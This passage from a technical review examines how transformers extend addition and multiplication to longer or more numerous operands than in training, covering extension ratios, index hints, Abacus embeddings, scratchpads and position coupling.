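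The ratio depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. Under the assumptions of constant accuracy $p$ and independent errors, Sinha and colleagues derive the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If a model has 99.99% accuracy per token, its accuracy on whole answers stays above a 99% threshold for answers of up to about 100 tokens, above 90% for up to about 1,050, and above 50% for up to about 6,900. In Cho's format, if the operand count equals the operand length, those limits are 8 operands of 8 digits, 30 of 30 digits, and 81 of 81 digits. If the training range ended at 10, the model's extension ratio would be 0.8, 3 or 8.1, depending on the threshold.

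Published ratios use different accuracy thresholds. On a grid extending to 30 operands of 30 digits, Cho's two-layer model with two attention heads per layer reached at least 90% in every cell, while their six-layer baseline reached at least 67.8%, so only the two-layer model covers the whole grid at a 90% threshold. For multiplication, the same paper reports at least 78.55% on operands of up to 20 and 15 digits after training on up to 10 digits each, which gives ratios of 2 and 1.5.

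The unit matters as much. Going from 10 operands of 10 digits to 30 of 30 can count as any of the following:

| Unit | Largest in training | Largest in test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand length, or operand count | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Digits in the question, without padding | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| Tokens the model must write | 132 | 1,023 | 7.75 |

Cho and colleagues describe their result as roughly 2 to 3 times, the most modest of these descriptions. The token count better reflects how many chances the model has to make a mistake. For two-operand addition without a scratchpad, the different units give nearly the same ratio, because the question and the answer both grow in proportion to the operand length. A ratio of 3 in a two-operand paper is therefore a much smaller increase in work than a ratio of 3 on both of Cho's axes.

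The ratio also varies with training length, even when the recipe stays the same. Zhou and colleagues got 1.0 after training on up to 10 digits, 1.25 after 20, 1.5 after 30 and 2.5 after 40. McLeish and colleagues report a ratio of 6, from 20 digits to 120, and contrast it with the earlier 2.5. However, they used a threshold of 95% rather than 98%, tested only equally long operands at these lengths, and trained on up to 20 digits rather than 40. For training on up to 20 digits, the ratio rose from 1.25 to 6, a larger improvement than from 2.5 to 6. The longest sums went from 100 digits to 120. The two papers also summarised their training runs differently, and Zhou's 2.5 is the best of ten runs.

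The ratio can be too low if testing stops too early. Cho's grid stops at 30, so a model with 90% in the last cell has a ratio of at least 3. Gaps between the tested sizes can also lower the ratio. Kuo and colleagues train on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, test at 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60, and report the largest of these lengths at which average accuracy is at least 90%. If the result is 40, the model may also reach 90% at 44. This definition doesn't require 90% at every shorter length, so the whole curve is worth checking for dips.

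### What 1,000 problems can show

A cell with 1,000 problems and no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of problems, or about 3% for McLeish's cells of 100 problems and 0.15% for Barman's bands of 2,000.

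If a model fails on one problem in a thousand throughout the training range, about 33 of the 90 cells there would still show 100% by chance. If all 90 cells showed no errors, pooling their results would limit the average error rate to at most about 0.003%, but one cell could still be considerably worse than the rest.

Sampling error also affects scores below 100%. If a model's true accuracy in a cell is 90%, its score will usually be within 2 percentage points of that on 1,000 problems, and within 6 on 100. With 100 problems, neighbouring cells that score 88% and 93% may therefore have the same true accuracy, and the exact point where a model crosses a 90% threshold is uncertain.

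These limits hold for problems drawn in the same way as the test set, and a sample can easily miss a rare kind of problem. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke trained a model to state how often each value occurs in a short sequence, and ran it on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42, all of which contained some value six or seven times. A random sample of 1,000 of those inputs would have had an 88% chance of missing all 42 failures. They could check every input because the task was so small, whereas the single cell $\mathcal{T}_A(30,30)$ has more than $10^{898}$ possible problems.

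## Longer operands: what was measured and what the models had already seen

Much of a sum of two 100-digit numbers may be familiar to a model trained on up to 20 digits, because the sum uses the same ten digits and the same rule for each column. Depending on the design, training may also have included sequences as long as the test problem, the labels that mark its columns, or even a few problems of the same length. The meaning of a score on longer operands therefore depends on which parts of the test were new to the model.

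### Early tests, 2021 and 2023

The early experiments tested much smaller increases in length than later ones do. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues trained T5 models of four sizes on sums of up to 50 digits, then tested them on numbers drawn uniformly below 10^60, most of which have 60 digits. A marker after every digit gave its power of ten, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With the digits in ordinary order, the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, got 98.8% of the sums right. The smaller ones scored 0.4%, 86.2% and 44.2%, in order of size. When training also went up to 60 digits, all four scored at least 99.8%.

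Markers above 10e50 never occurred in the 50-digit training sums. But T5 had already been pretrained on a large body of ordinary text, which presumably contained many numbers in the fifties, so it may have learned that 52 follows 51. Nogueira and colleagues did compare T5 with models that lacked this pretraining, but only on sums within the training range, where T5 needed about a tenth as many examples. How much pretraining helped with the 60-digit sums is therefore unknown.

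One typical error suggests that unfamiliar markers were part of the difficulty. A model trained on up to 30 digits began its answer to a 60-digit sum with the correct markers, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27 and counted down correctly to 10e0. The jump skipped ten digits and landed on a marker that had occurred in training. Shorter training ranges gave even worse results. After training on up to 15 digits, the three larger models scored zero on 20 digits.

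Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on sums of up to 5 digits in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. With an absolute position encoding, these models solved at most 3.1% of 6-digit sums and none of 10 digits or more. With a relative encoding, the best design solved 98.3% of 15-digit sums, but no design in this comparison averaged more than 21.3% at 20 digits. Going from 5 digits to 15 is an extension ratio of 3, higher than the 2.5 that McLeish and colleagues later cited as the record before their own. However, Jelassi's models are of a different type, which produces all the digits of an answer at once.

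The format of these problems made the longer ones more like the training problems than they look. Jelassi and colleagues gave each operand 20 places in training too, and filled the unused places after the digits with padding. A 5-digit training sum therefore had 41 input tokens, as many as a 20-digit test sum. If the operands were equally long, digits of the same column were 21 tokens apart in both. A relative encoding represents that distance the same way at every position, so a rule learned in the first five places can carry over to the next fifteen. With an absolute encoding, the vectors for places 6 to 20 had occurred only with padding in training. On addition without carries, the models with absolute encoding typically got only the five leftmost digits right.

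### A few long examples in the training set

Relative encoding did not help with multiplication. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 5 digits by numbers of up to 3, and accuracy on 6-digit numbers was zero with all three encodings they tried. After further training on 1,000 long examples, a model could handle 35-digit numbers but could no longer multiply the short ones.

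A method they call priming worked better. They included 50 examples with 35-digit numbers in the 5,000-example training set from the start, and the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on both short and long problems. These examples stayed the same throughout training, and the model saw each one about 1,500 times. Since there are 9 × 10^34 numbers with 35 digits, recall cannot explain its success on new ones. The method failed with fewer than 25 long examples.

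This is not length generalisation by the usual definition, because the training data included 35-digit numbers. It does show that a model can learn a new length from very few examples once it has learned the task at shorter lengths. But the model learned only the lengths it had examples of. After priming with 35-digit numbers alone, it could not multiply numbers of intermediate lengths, and after priming with even lengths, it solved even lengths but failed on odd ones. Jelassi and colleagues then used 500 long examples, an average of about 17 per length, to cover every length from 6 to 35, and accuracy exceeded 95% at all of them.

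A procedure that works column by column would handle 33 and 34 digits the same way. What these models learned still depended on particular lengths, even though a test at 35 digits alone would have given a nearly perfect score.

### Index hints

Later experiments concentrated on helping the model find the right digits. Zhou and colleagues divide addition into two subtasks: identifying the digits that belong together, and adding them with the carry. The second has only 200 possible inputs (ten values for each of two digits and two for the carry), and short sums already cover them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore expected errors on longer sums to come mainly from the first subtask.

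Index hints address it by labelling the columns. The model receives and writes a letter or other symbol before each digit, and digits in the same column have the same symbol. With reversed digits and a zero added to make room for a final carry, 57+48=105 becomes

$$\texttt{a7b5c0+a8b4c0=a5b0c1}$$

The model writes the symbol "b" before the tens digit of the answer. It can then find "b" in each operand and read the digit that follows, here 5 and 4. Transformers readily learn to find an earlier copy of a token and read what comes after it, so the model doesn't need to count places.

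If the symbols always started at "a", a model trained on 40 digits would never have encountered the symbol for the 60th column. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an ordered list of 102 symbols and started each problem at a random point in it. The same sum could also appear as

$$\texttt{k7l5m0+k8l4m0=k5l0m1}$$

A 40-digit sum needs 41 symbols, which can start at any of 62 points in the list. A 100-digit sum needs 101, so it can start at only two. It uses almost the entire list, but every symbol and every pair of consecutive symbols has occurred in training. If all starting points are equally likely and the list does not wrap around, even the first symbol, one of the two rarest, should appear in about 1.25% of the training problems, or some 375,000 of the 30 million examples.

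Without hints, none of the position encodings that Zhou and colleagues tested worked on sums longer than those in training. Two of them, FIRE and no explicit encoding, did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range. Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained on up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding together digits next to the ones they should have used. This supports their view that finding the digits was the harder subtask.

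### Randomised positions

Hints label the columns, but longer operands still make the sequence longer. With a hint before every digit, a 40-digit problem and its answer take 248 tokens, and a 100-digit problem and its answer take 608. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by randomising the positions, a method Anian Ruoss and colleagues proposed in 2023.

Normally the tokens of "57+48=" have positions 1 to 6. With randomised positions, the training software draws six different numbers from a much larger range, say 1 to 1,000, and assigns them in increasing order. The six tokens might get 12, 60, 61, 190, 305 and 877 in one training step and a different set in the next. The numbers still give the order of the tokens, but their exact values and the gaps between them no longer carry information. A test problem of 608 tokens then uses position numbers from a range that training already covered.

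This improved results considerably with FIRE but made them worse with KerpleLog, another relative encoding. Making the positions familiar therefore does not always help, because it also removes exact distances that some designs may use.

Models trained with hints, FIRE, randomised positions and reversed digits extended from 40 digits to 100 in the best of ten training runs, which varied widely. Models trained the same way on shorter sums extended much less or not at all, even though random starting points also gave them access to all 102 symbols. The models therefore needed practice on fairly long sums as well as familiar symbols.

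### Abacus embeddings

Index hints double the length of the answer. McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position encoding, where it takes up no tokens. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits of each operand and of the answer, starting from the units. Each position number has its own learned vector, and the plus and equals signs get the number 0.

Here, too, the numbering starts at a random point during training. The offset, $\beta$, is a whole number from 1 to a maximum $k$, normally 100, and all operands and answers in a training step share it. The $j$-th digit of a number then has position

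$$\beta+j-1$$

The table shows the positions for 57+48=105 in reversed order, with two different offsets.

| Token | 7 | 5 | + | 8 | 4 | = | 5 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Offset 88 | 88 | 89 | 0 | 88 | 89 | 0 | 88 | 89 | 90 |

With an offset of 88, a sum of two 2-digit numbers trains the vectors for positions 88, 89 and 90. At test time the offset is always 1, so these vectors mark the 88th, 89th and 90th digits of a long number. Although the model has never processed a 90-digit number, it has added two digits at position 90.

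For training operands of up to $L$ digits, the highest position that an operand digit can have is

$$k+L-1$$

The limits McLeish and colleagues reported match this formula exactly. With $L=20$ and $k=101$, it gives 120, the length up to which five looped models all scored 95% or more. The answer can have one digit more than the operands, as it can in training. With $L=30$ and $k=175$, the formula gives 204, which is 6.8 times the training length and the largest extension ratio in the paper. When they trained models on up to 20 digits with $k$ set to 25, 50, 75 or 100, the models handled longer operands as $k$ increased.

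The experimenters' choice of settings thus largely determined the extension ratio. For a fixed training range, raising $k$ increases the ratio until the highest positions become too rare in training. With $L=20$ and $k=100$, about 14% of the training problems have an operand digit at position 50, but only about 0.1% have one at position 119. McLeish and colleagues found that models with large values of $k$ struggled with the highest positions because training examples of them were so rare, and they expect longer training to solve the problem.

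A 100-digit sum still differed from the training problems in several ways. In training, the positions within one problem never differed by more than 20. At test time, positions 1 and 100 occur together, and for each column the model has to pick the right digit from 100 in each operand, rather than from at most 20. Carries can also pass through more columns than in any training problem. Across three training runs, standard transformers with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on the grid of operand lengths up to 100, excluding the training range. Looped ones, which also receive the input again at every pass, averaged 99.1% across three runs.

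The method described so far labels columns only. Cho and colleagues add further levels of position numbers to handle many operands.

### Longer practice on related tasks

*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on longer examples of one task helps a model with longer examples of another. Small transformers with rotary encoding that learned only addition with up to 16 digits could not add longer numbers reliably. When trained on addition together with helper tasks of up to 32 digits, many of the models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, though results varied between training runs. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits.

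Two of the helper tasks were parts of addition. One was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark the columns that receive a carry. For 57+48, with the digits reversed, the first answer is 590 and the second is 011. Adding these column by column, again without carries, gives 501, which is the reversed sum. The model had therefore practised every step at 32 digits except this last combination. That practice is much more help than a familiar set of labels. Using both helper tasks gave more transfer than using either alone, and column sums helped more than carry marks.

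Training on subtraction with up to 32 digits also helped models add longer numbers, although subtraction supplies the parts of addition less directly. The two procedures are closely related, since both work through the columns from the right and carry or borrow between them.

Cai and colleagues used a control task to test whether long inputs alone would have the same effect. The model received two operands of up to 32 digits in the usual addition format and only had to copy the first one. This did not improve its performance on long sums. The copying task used sequences as long as those in the other helper tasks and covered the same input positions, but it never required the model to combine digits from the two operands. Familiarity with long inputs was therefore not enough, and the model needed practice on a related operation at that length.

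Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues switched off attention heads (the separate units that perform attention in each layer) one at a time and recorded how much accuracy each task lost. At the points in training when addition kept pace with subtraction on long inputs, the two tasks also depended on more similar sets of heads. The researchers found no such relationship with the copying task.

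Pretraining on text may work in a similar way. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its pretraining and trained each on short sums. The later the stage, the better the model did on sums longer than those in training, although it could solve almost none of these before the additional training. This makes it more plausible that pretraining contributed to T5's success on 60-digit sums. It also means a pretrained model's stated training scope leaves out part of what prepared it for the test.

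### Loops without position numbers

Looped transformers can use more computation on longer problems by running more loops. Kuo and colleagues trained such models on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. The models had no explicit position encoding, so longer operands did not introduce unfamiliar position numbers.

Longer operands may expose the model to unfamiliar loop counts instead of unfamiliar position numbers. Training used at most 20 loops, but a model that runs one loop per digit must run 60 at the longest test length. Models trained this way solved 14.3% of the sums, averaged over all test lengths.

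Kuo and colleagues obtained better results when the model learned when to stop. An additional component assigns a probability to each possible number of loops, and during training one number is drawn from this distribution for each example. If the prediction after that many loops is good, the component raises the probability of that number in similar cases. The main network also learns to answer after varying numbers of loops. At test time the model uses the most probable number, up to a limit of 30.

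With this rule, accuracy averaged 39.2%. When the scoring used the answer key to choose the best number of loops, accuracy averaged 45.0% and stayed at 90% or more up to 30 digits. This is a modest extension compared with reaching 120 digits after training on 20, but the model had no labels for the additional columns.

The same study also tests models on copying sequences, which involves no arithmetic. It again uses the answer key to choose the number of loops. Models trained on the four schedules averaged between 43% and 69% on sequences of 20 to 60 symbols. Models of this type evidently have trouble with length itself, so their failures on long sums may not come from difficulty with the rule for addition.

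### A memory tool for reading digits

The experiments in *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) removed more of the difficulty than any of the others. They mainly used state space models, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. The paper proves that such a model must fail on long enough sums if it has to work from memory alone, because the number of possible answers eventually exceeds the number of states the memory can be in.

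They therefore stored the problem outside the model and gave the model a tool for reading it. The model can place a pointer on a digit, move it one place to the left or right, and read the digit there. To add two numbers, it reads one digit from each, adds them with the carry, writes the result and moves on to the next column. The training examples spell out this procedure, including every command to the tool.

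After training on sums of up to 5 digits, the state space model Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers without error, and an older type of recurrent network did the same. An answer counted as correct only if the entire written procedure was also correct. In multiplication by 1-digit and 2-digit numbers, Mamba generalized from 10-digit numbers to 1,000-digit numbers, again with 100% accuracy.

Almost nothing in a single step is new at 1,000 digits. Each step still involves one of the same 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Short sums cover all of these many times over, since 2,000 training steps with at least 128 problems each make more than 250,000 problems. The model also never needs to represent the number of the column it is working on. Malach and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the method requires this kind of coverage, with nearly all combinations of internal state and input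 symbol having occurred in training.

The training examples had already shown the models the procedure, so the experiment tests whether they can keep carrying it out on longer operands. The transformers received the same examples and tool but could not add numbers longer than those in training. In multiplication by 1-digit numbers, the better of the two transformers scored 79% at 20 digits after training on up to 10. Without the tool, or with only a single use of it, models extended little or not at all to longer sums.

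### Does earlier exposure spoil the test?

For each experiment, the table gives the longest or most informative test length and the parts of the test that training had already covered.

| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Already seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | up to 50 digits | up to 60 digits | 98.8% (largest model) | ordinary text; markers up to 10e50 |
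| Jelassi and colleagues, addition | up to 5 digits | 15 digits | 98.3% | padded sequences of full length |
| Jelassi and colleagues, multiplication | up to 5 by 3 digits, plus 50 long examples | 35 by 3 digits | nearly 100% | the test length itself |
| Zhou and colleagues | up to 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% (best of ten runs) | all 102 index hints; the range of positions |
| McLeish and colleagues | up to 20 digits | 120 digits | at least 95% | position numbers for every column |
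| Cai and colleagues | up to 16 digits, helper tasks up to 32 | up to 32 digits | close to the helper tasks in the best runs | related operations at the test length |
| Kuo and colleagues | fewer than 20 binary digits | 30 binary digits | at least 90% (answer key chooses the loops) | up to 20 loops; no position numbers |
| Malach and colleagues | up to 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% | every step of the written procedure |

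A sceptic can argue that several of these tests are not really outside the range. McLeish and colleagues had to decide before training how long the test problems could be, and then provided position numbers up to that length. Someone who has learned to add in columns doesn't need to prepare for the 95th column. The models also tended to stop working where their preparation ended, whether that was the highest trained position number in McLeish's experiments, the length of the helper tasks in Cai's, or the individual lengths of the added examples in Jelassi's. One would not expect this of a procedure that works for any length.

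The reply is that position numbers have nothing to do with addition. If a position never occurred in training, its learned vector consists of arbitrary values, so a failure there is no evidence that the model can't add. On this view, the network's design creates an obstacle, and the test measures whether the model can apply the column rule to more columns only after random offsets remove that obstacle.

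The reply seems mostly right about labels and position numbers. They do not provide the answers to long sums, and they do not produce success by themselves. Zhou's models had all the hints and still failed at 11 digits after training on 10. Cai's copying task familiarised models with long inputs but did not improve their addition. McLeish and colleagues measured a real extension of the column rule, from at most 20 columns at a time to 120. Their result supports a claim about sums within the range of trained positions, but not about sums of any length.

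The objection is stronger when training includes the operation at the test length. Cai's two partial tasks cover most of 32-digit addition, and priming adds complete problems of the tested length to the training data. These experiments are better evidence of how little extra practice a model needs than of what it can do without any.

Testing on both sides of the highest trained label can show whether labels or computation set the limit. In McLeish's experiments, models trained with a wider range of position numbers could add longer numbers, even though the training sums stayed the same length, so the labels were the main constraint. Zhou's models, trained on up to 20 digits, had labels for 100-digit sums but reached only 25 digits, so something other than missing labels limited them.

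## More operands than in training

Extra operands change the calculation for each column of digits, whereas longer operands repeat the same calculation over more columns. If a model writes the sum without intermediate results, each digit of the answer depends on a digit from every operand, so the number of tokens the model must use for each digit grows with the number of operands.

Column totals grow as well. With $m$ operands, the digits in a column add up to at most $9m$ and the incoming carry is at most $m-1$, so the total can reach

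$$9m+(m-1)=10m-1$$

The largest possible column total, including the carry, is 19 for two operands, 99 for ten and 129 for thirteen. Training on up to ten operands therefore never includes a column total of 100 or more, however long the operands are.

Attention makes this harder because an attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens it reads, with weights that add up to 1. Ten digits that add up to 52 average 5.2, while thirteen digits with the same total average 4. A model that adds by averaging therefore has to account correctly for the number of operands, including counts that never occurred in training.

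### Models that write the sum directly

Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, generated school mathematics questions of many types and trained several networks on two million questions of each type. The networks read each question character by character and had to write the answer directly. Within the training range, the best network, a transformer, scored at least 90% on adding and subtracting several numbers. Some extrapolation tests used larger numbers than in training, and others used more numbers. The networks did well at adding and subtracting larger numbers but failed completely at adding more numbers.

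Saxton and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to add all the numbers at once instead of working through subtotals. The transformer scored only about 50% on expressions that mix all four operations with brackets, which fits this explanation because such expressions are hard to solve without intermediate values.

A test with sums of ones is harder to explain. The networks added 1+1+…+1 correctly for up to six ones, but for seven ones they answered 6. Training had included sums of up to ten numbers, and the same networks could add seven different numbers, some with three digits. Saxton and colleagues suggest that the networks form subtotals but rely on differences between the numbers to keep track of the subtotals, and so fail when the numbers are identical. That conflicts with their other explanation, and they say they have no good explanation for the result.

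The Neural GPU is a network that applies the same local operation as many times as the input is long. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained it to multiply three binary numbers. It could not learn this directly. When it first learned products of two numbers and then moved on to three, it fitted the training problems but got every test problem wrong. It did best when the number of factors varied at random from one training problem to the next. Because training included products of three numbers, this did not test the network on more operands than it had seen, but it suggests that varying the operand count helps a network find a more general procedure.

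Price and colleagues also trained the Neural GPU on 41-character binary expressions with all four operations, and it solved 30% of 201-character expressions. A 41-character expression can contain at most 21 numbers, while a 201-character example in the paper contains 47, so many of the solved problems probably had more operands than any in training. However, long stretches of that example multiply out to zero, so a network could get the value right without handling every number correctly.

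### Larger carries in language models

Language models that answer directly have had similar trouble. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested three older models on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers, with 5,000 problems for each operand count. Nobody outside the developers knows how many such sums the models' training data contained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked example.

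| Operands | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.2 | 95.5 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 96.5 | 66.4 | 37.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 93.4 | 64.9 | 41.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the decline to carries. The models write the leftmost digit first, and the evidence suggests that they use only the next column to the right to estimate the carry. With two operands, the carry is ambiguous only when the digits in that column add up to 9. In 147+255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. With four operands, the units can carry as much as 3, so the carry into the hundreds is ambiguous whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3.

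Baeumel and colleagues calculate that if the model guesses in these cases, it will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time with two operands, 87.8% with four and 54% with eleven. They treat all column totals as equally likely. Weighting the totals by how often random digits produce them gives 95% for two operands and 85% for four, so accuracy still falls as the number of operands grows.

Carries can't fully explain the errors, though. The units digit of a sum doesn't depend on a carry, yet Gemma's accuracy on it fell from 98.0% with two operands to 21.3% with six. The model evidently also had trouble adding the digits in a single column. Baeumel and colleagues found that with 8 to 11 operands, the models did worse than the researchers' own explanation predicts, and they suspect that such sums were rare in training.

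### Running totals and two levels of position numbers

The running totals that Cho and colleagues use as a scratchpad keep the number of digits to combine constant. For 57+48+96, the full sequence is

$$\texttt{057+048+096=000>750>501>102}$$

To write the last total, the model adds 96 to the previous total, 105, which appears in reverse as 501. The units give 5+6=11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. The tens give 0+9+1=10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1+0+1=2, so it writes 2. The model has now written 102, which is 201 in ordinary order.

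The model still has to find the right two digits. The original position coupling marks only the column, so it can't show which operand comes next. Cho and colleagues therefore give each token a second position number, which identifies the operand or total it belongs to.

| Tokens | 057 | + | 048 | + | 096 | = | 000 | > | 750 | > | 501 | > | 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
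| Level 1 (column) | 432 | 1 | 432 | 1 | 432 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 | 1 | 234 |
| Level 2 (which number) | 111 | 1 | 222 | 2 | 333 | 1 | 111 | 2 | 222 | 3 | 333 | 4 | 444 |

The two numbers the model has to add always share a level-2 number. For example, the operand 096 and the total 501 both have the level-2 number 3, and their sum, the next total, has 4. Digits in the same column of the two numbers also share a level-1 number. To write the tens digit of the last total, the model needs the 9 in 096 and the 0 in 501, which are both labelled 3 on both levels.

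As with Abacus embeddings, the numbering on each level starts at a random point during training, and it can go up to 40 on both levels. Training therefore covers all the position numbers used in the tests, although no single training problem uses that many. The largest training problems use 12 position numbers on level 1 and 11 on level 2, while a sum of 30 numbers of 30 digits uses 33 and 31.

### Results with and without the scratchpad

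Cho and colleagues first tried the method on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. This is like adding many one-digit operands and keeping only whether the total is odd, so the number of operands can grow while their length stays the same. The scratchpad records the parity after each digit, so 0101 produces 0110. Without it, models with rotary encoding, FIRE or no explicit encoding fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, on strings slightly longer than those in training. With it, models with FIRE or no explicit encoding worked well up to 35 digits, and models with position coupling were nearly perfect up to 100.

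For addition, they trained six-layer models with 63 million parameters on their standard training set, $\mathcal{S}_A(10,10)$, and tested them on the full grid. The table gives the median results over several training runs.

| Position encoding | Without scratchpad | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| None | near zero outside the range | barely solves 13 operands of 12 digits |
| FIRE | near zero outside the range | barely solves 13 operands of 12 digits |
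| Position coupling | near zero outside the range (one level) | at least 67.8% in every cell up to 30 operands of 30 digits |

All the models without a scratchpad could solve problems within the training range. Position coupling alone did not help them with more operands, since finding every digit in a column does not make it easier to add thirteen of them. The scratchpad alone extended the range only slightly, but combining it with position coupling worked far better.

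The improvement over earlier work was large. Cho and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Guhao Feng and colleagues, in which models that wrote out their reasoning went from 15 operands in training to 18 in testing. Cho and colleagues' own earlier work had handled only sums of exactly three numbers.

Cho and colleagues also varied the maximum operand count and length in training, setting both to 7, 10 or 13, and models trained with a higher maximum solved larger problems. Sums of seven 7-digit numbers already contain every combination of two digits and a carry that the running totals require, so the larger training problems must have helped with something else, perhaps picking out the right tokens in a long sequence.

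Removing the zero-padding reduced accuracy moderately. The models still performed well with more operands than in training, and their accuracy stayed reasonable for operands of fewer than 25 digits. Padding therefore seems to matter more when operands are longer than when there are more of them.

Cho and colleagues tried twelve combinations of one to six layers and two to eight attention heads per layer, and found no clear trend in performance with the number of layers or heads. A one-layer model with four heads outperformed the six-layer model, as did the two-layer model with two heads per layer that reached 90% across the grid. They suspect that the lack of a trend is due to chance differences between training runs.

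Part of the irregularity has a simpler cause, the width of each head. One layer with eight heads did worse than one layer with four, but the total width was the same, so each of the eight heads was half as wide. Accuracy improved when Cho and colleagues doubled the width of each of the eight heads, and fell when they halved the width of each of the four.

### What the attention maps show

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each earlier token when the model writes the next one. Cho and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 sums of eleven 11-digit numbers, just outside the training range. In a one-layer model with the scratchpad and position coupling, a head typically concentrated on at most two tokens at a time, one in an operand and one in the latest running total, which is the pattern the method was designed to produce.

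By contrast, the attention map for a six-layer model with FIRE and no scratchpad contains eleven separate lines, one for each operand, so the head was reading a digit from all eleven numbers at each step. This model had trained on at most ten operands and solved almost no problems outside that range. It could apparently find the digits of the additional operand but not combine them into the right answer. This interpretation is tentative, because an attention map shows only where a head gets its information, not what the model then computes. But it fits the failure of position coupling without a scratchpad, where finding the digits should have been easy.

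### A one-layer transformer that can add any list up to a chosen size

Cho and colleagues also prove that a very small network is sufficient for this method. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for any maximum operand count $m$ and operand length $n$, there is a transformer with one layer and four attention heads that solves all sums up to that size, given the scratchpad and the two levels of position numbers. The vectors that represent its tokens need only

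$$d=O(\log_2(m+1)+\log_2(n+1))$$

entries. Doubling the largest count or length therefore adds only a fixed number of entries.

The proof specifies suitable weights. One head adds the two digits in the current column, and another adds the two digits in the previous column, which is enough to work out the carry. If those earlier digits are $a$ and $b$, and the model wrote the digit $w$ below them, then the carry is

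$$c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a+b-w \text{ is } 9 \text{ or } 10\\ 0 & \text{if } a+b-w \text{ is } -1 \text{ or } 0\end{cases}$$

For the tens digit of 201, the previous column contained 5 and 6, and the model wrote 1. Since 5+6−1=10, the carry is 1. The current column contains 0 and 9, so its total with the carry is 10 and the next digit is 0. The scratchpad doesn't need to include the carry, because the model can recover it from digits already there. The other two heads determine when a number ends and when the whole response ends.

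The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for a simplified transformer without the usual normalisation layers, but not that training will find them. In the experiments, one-layer models whose token vectors had between 64 and 512 entries differed greatly in accuracy. Cho and colleagues note that, according to the theorem, even the small models had enough capacity, and they believe that larger vectors make successful training easier.

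In practice, the one-layer model with two heads could handle more operands but not longer ones, while the one with four heads could do both. The theorem's construction is consistent with this result, but it does not prove that four heads are necessary. The construction also covers only sums up to the chosen maximum, so larger sums may need a network with larger vectors.

### Multiplication and the number of partial products

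Long multiplication involves adding several numbers. For 37×925, the school method multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, which gives the partial products 185, 74 and 333, and then adds them with the appropriate shifts. A longer second operand gives the model more partial products to add, and a longer first operand makes each of them longer.

Most earlier studies lengthened only one operand. Jelassi and colleagues limited the second operand to three digits, and Malach and colleagues limited it to one or two. Malach and colleagues found that training Mamba on first operands of up to 20 digits, instead of 5 or 10, made its results on long problems steadier, but they did not test it on additional partial products.

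Cho and colleagues divide the scratchpad for multiplication into two stages:

$$\texttt{37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243}$$

The first stage lists the partial products 185, 074 and 333 in reverse. The second stage adds them one at a time, starting from 185. Adding 740 gives 925, and adding 33,300 gives the answer, 34,225. A third level of position numbers handles the shifts by marking each digit's place value in the final answer. For example, the units digit of the second partial product gets the same level-3 number as the tens digit of the running total.

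The six-layer models were trained on operands of 1 to 10 digits. With either FIRE or no explicit position encoding, models using the scratchpad had some success multiplying two 12-digit numbers. With position coupling, median accuracy was at least 78.55% when one operand had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15.

At 20 by 15 digits, the model has to write up to 870 tokens, compared with 330 for the largest training problems. This length may be part of the reason the reported result stops at 20 by 15, since the position numbers extend far enough for products of two 30-digit numbers. An accuracy of 78.55% over 870 tokens corresponds to about one error in 3,600 tokens, if errors are independent.

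The results without a scratchpad are less clear. McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers with Abacus embeddings to multiply directly, and got nearly perfect accuracy inside the training range and nearly zero outside it. In a similar experiment by Cho and colleagues, the models failed even inside the training range. Cho and colleagues suspect differences in implementation, particularly in the attention layers. No model in either experiment could multiply directly when both operands were longer than in training.

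### Exact multiplication with local steps

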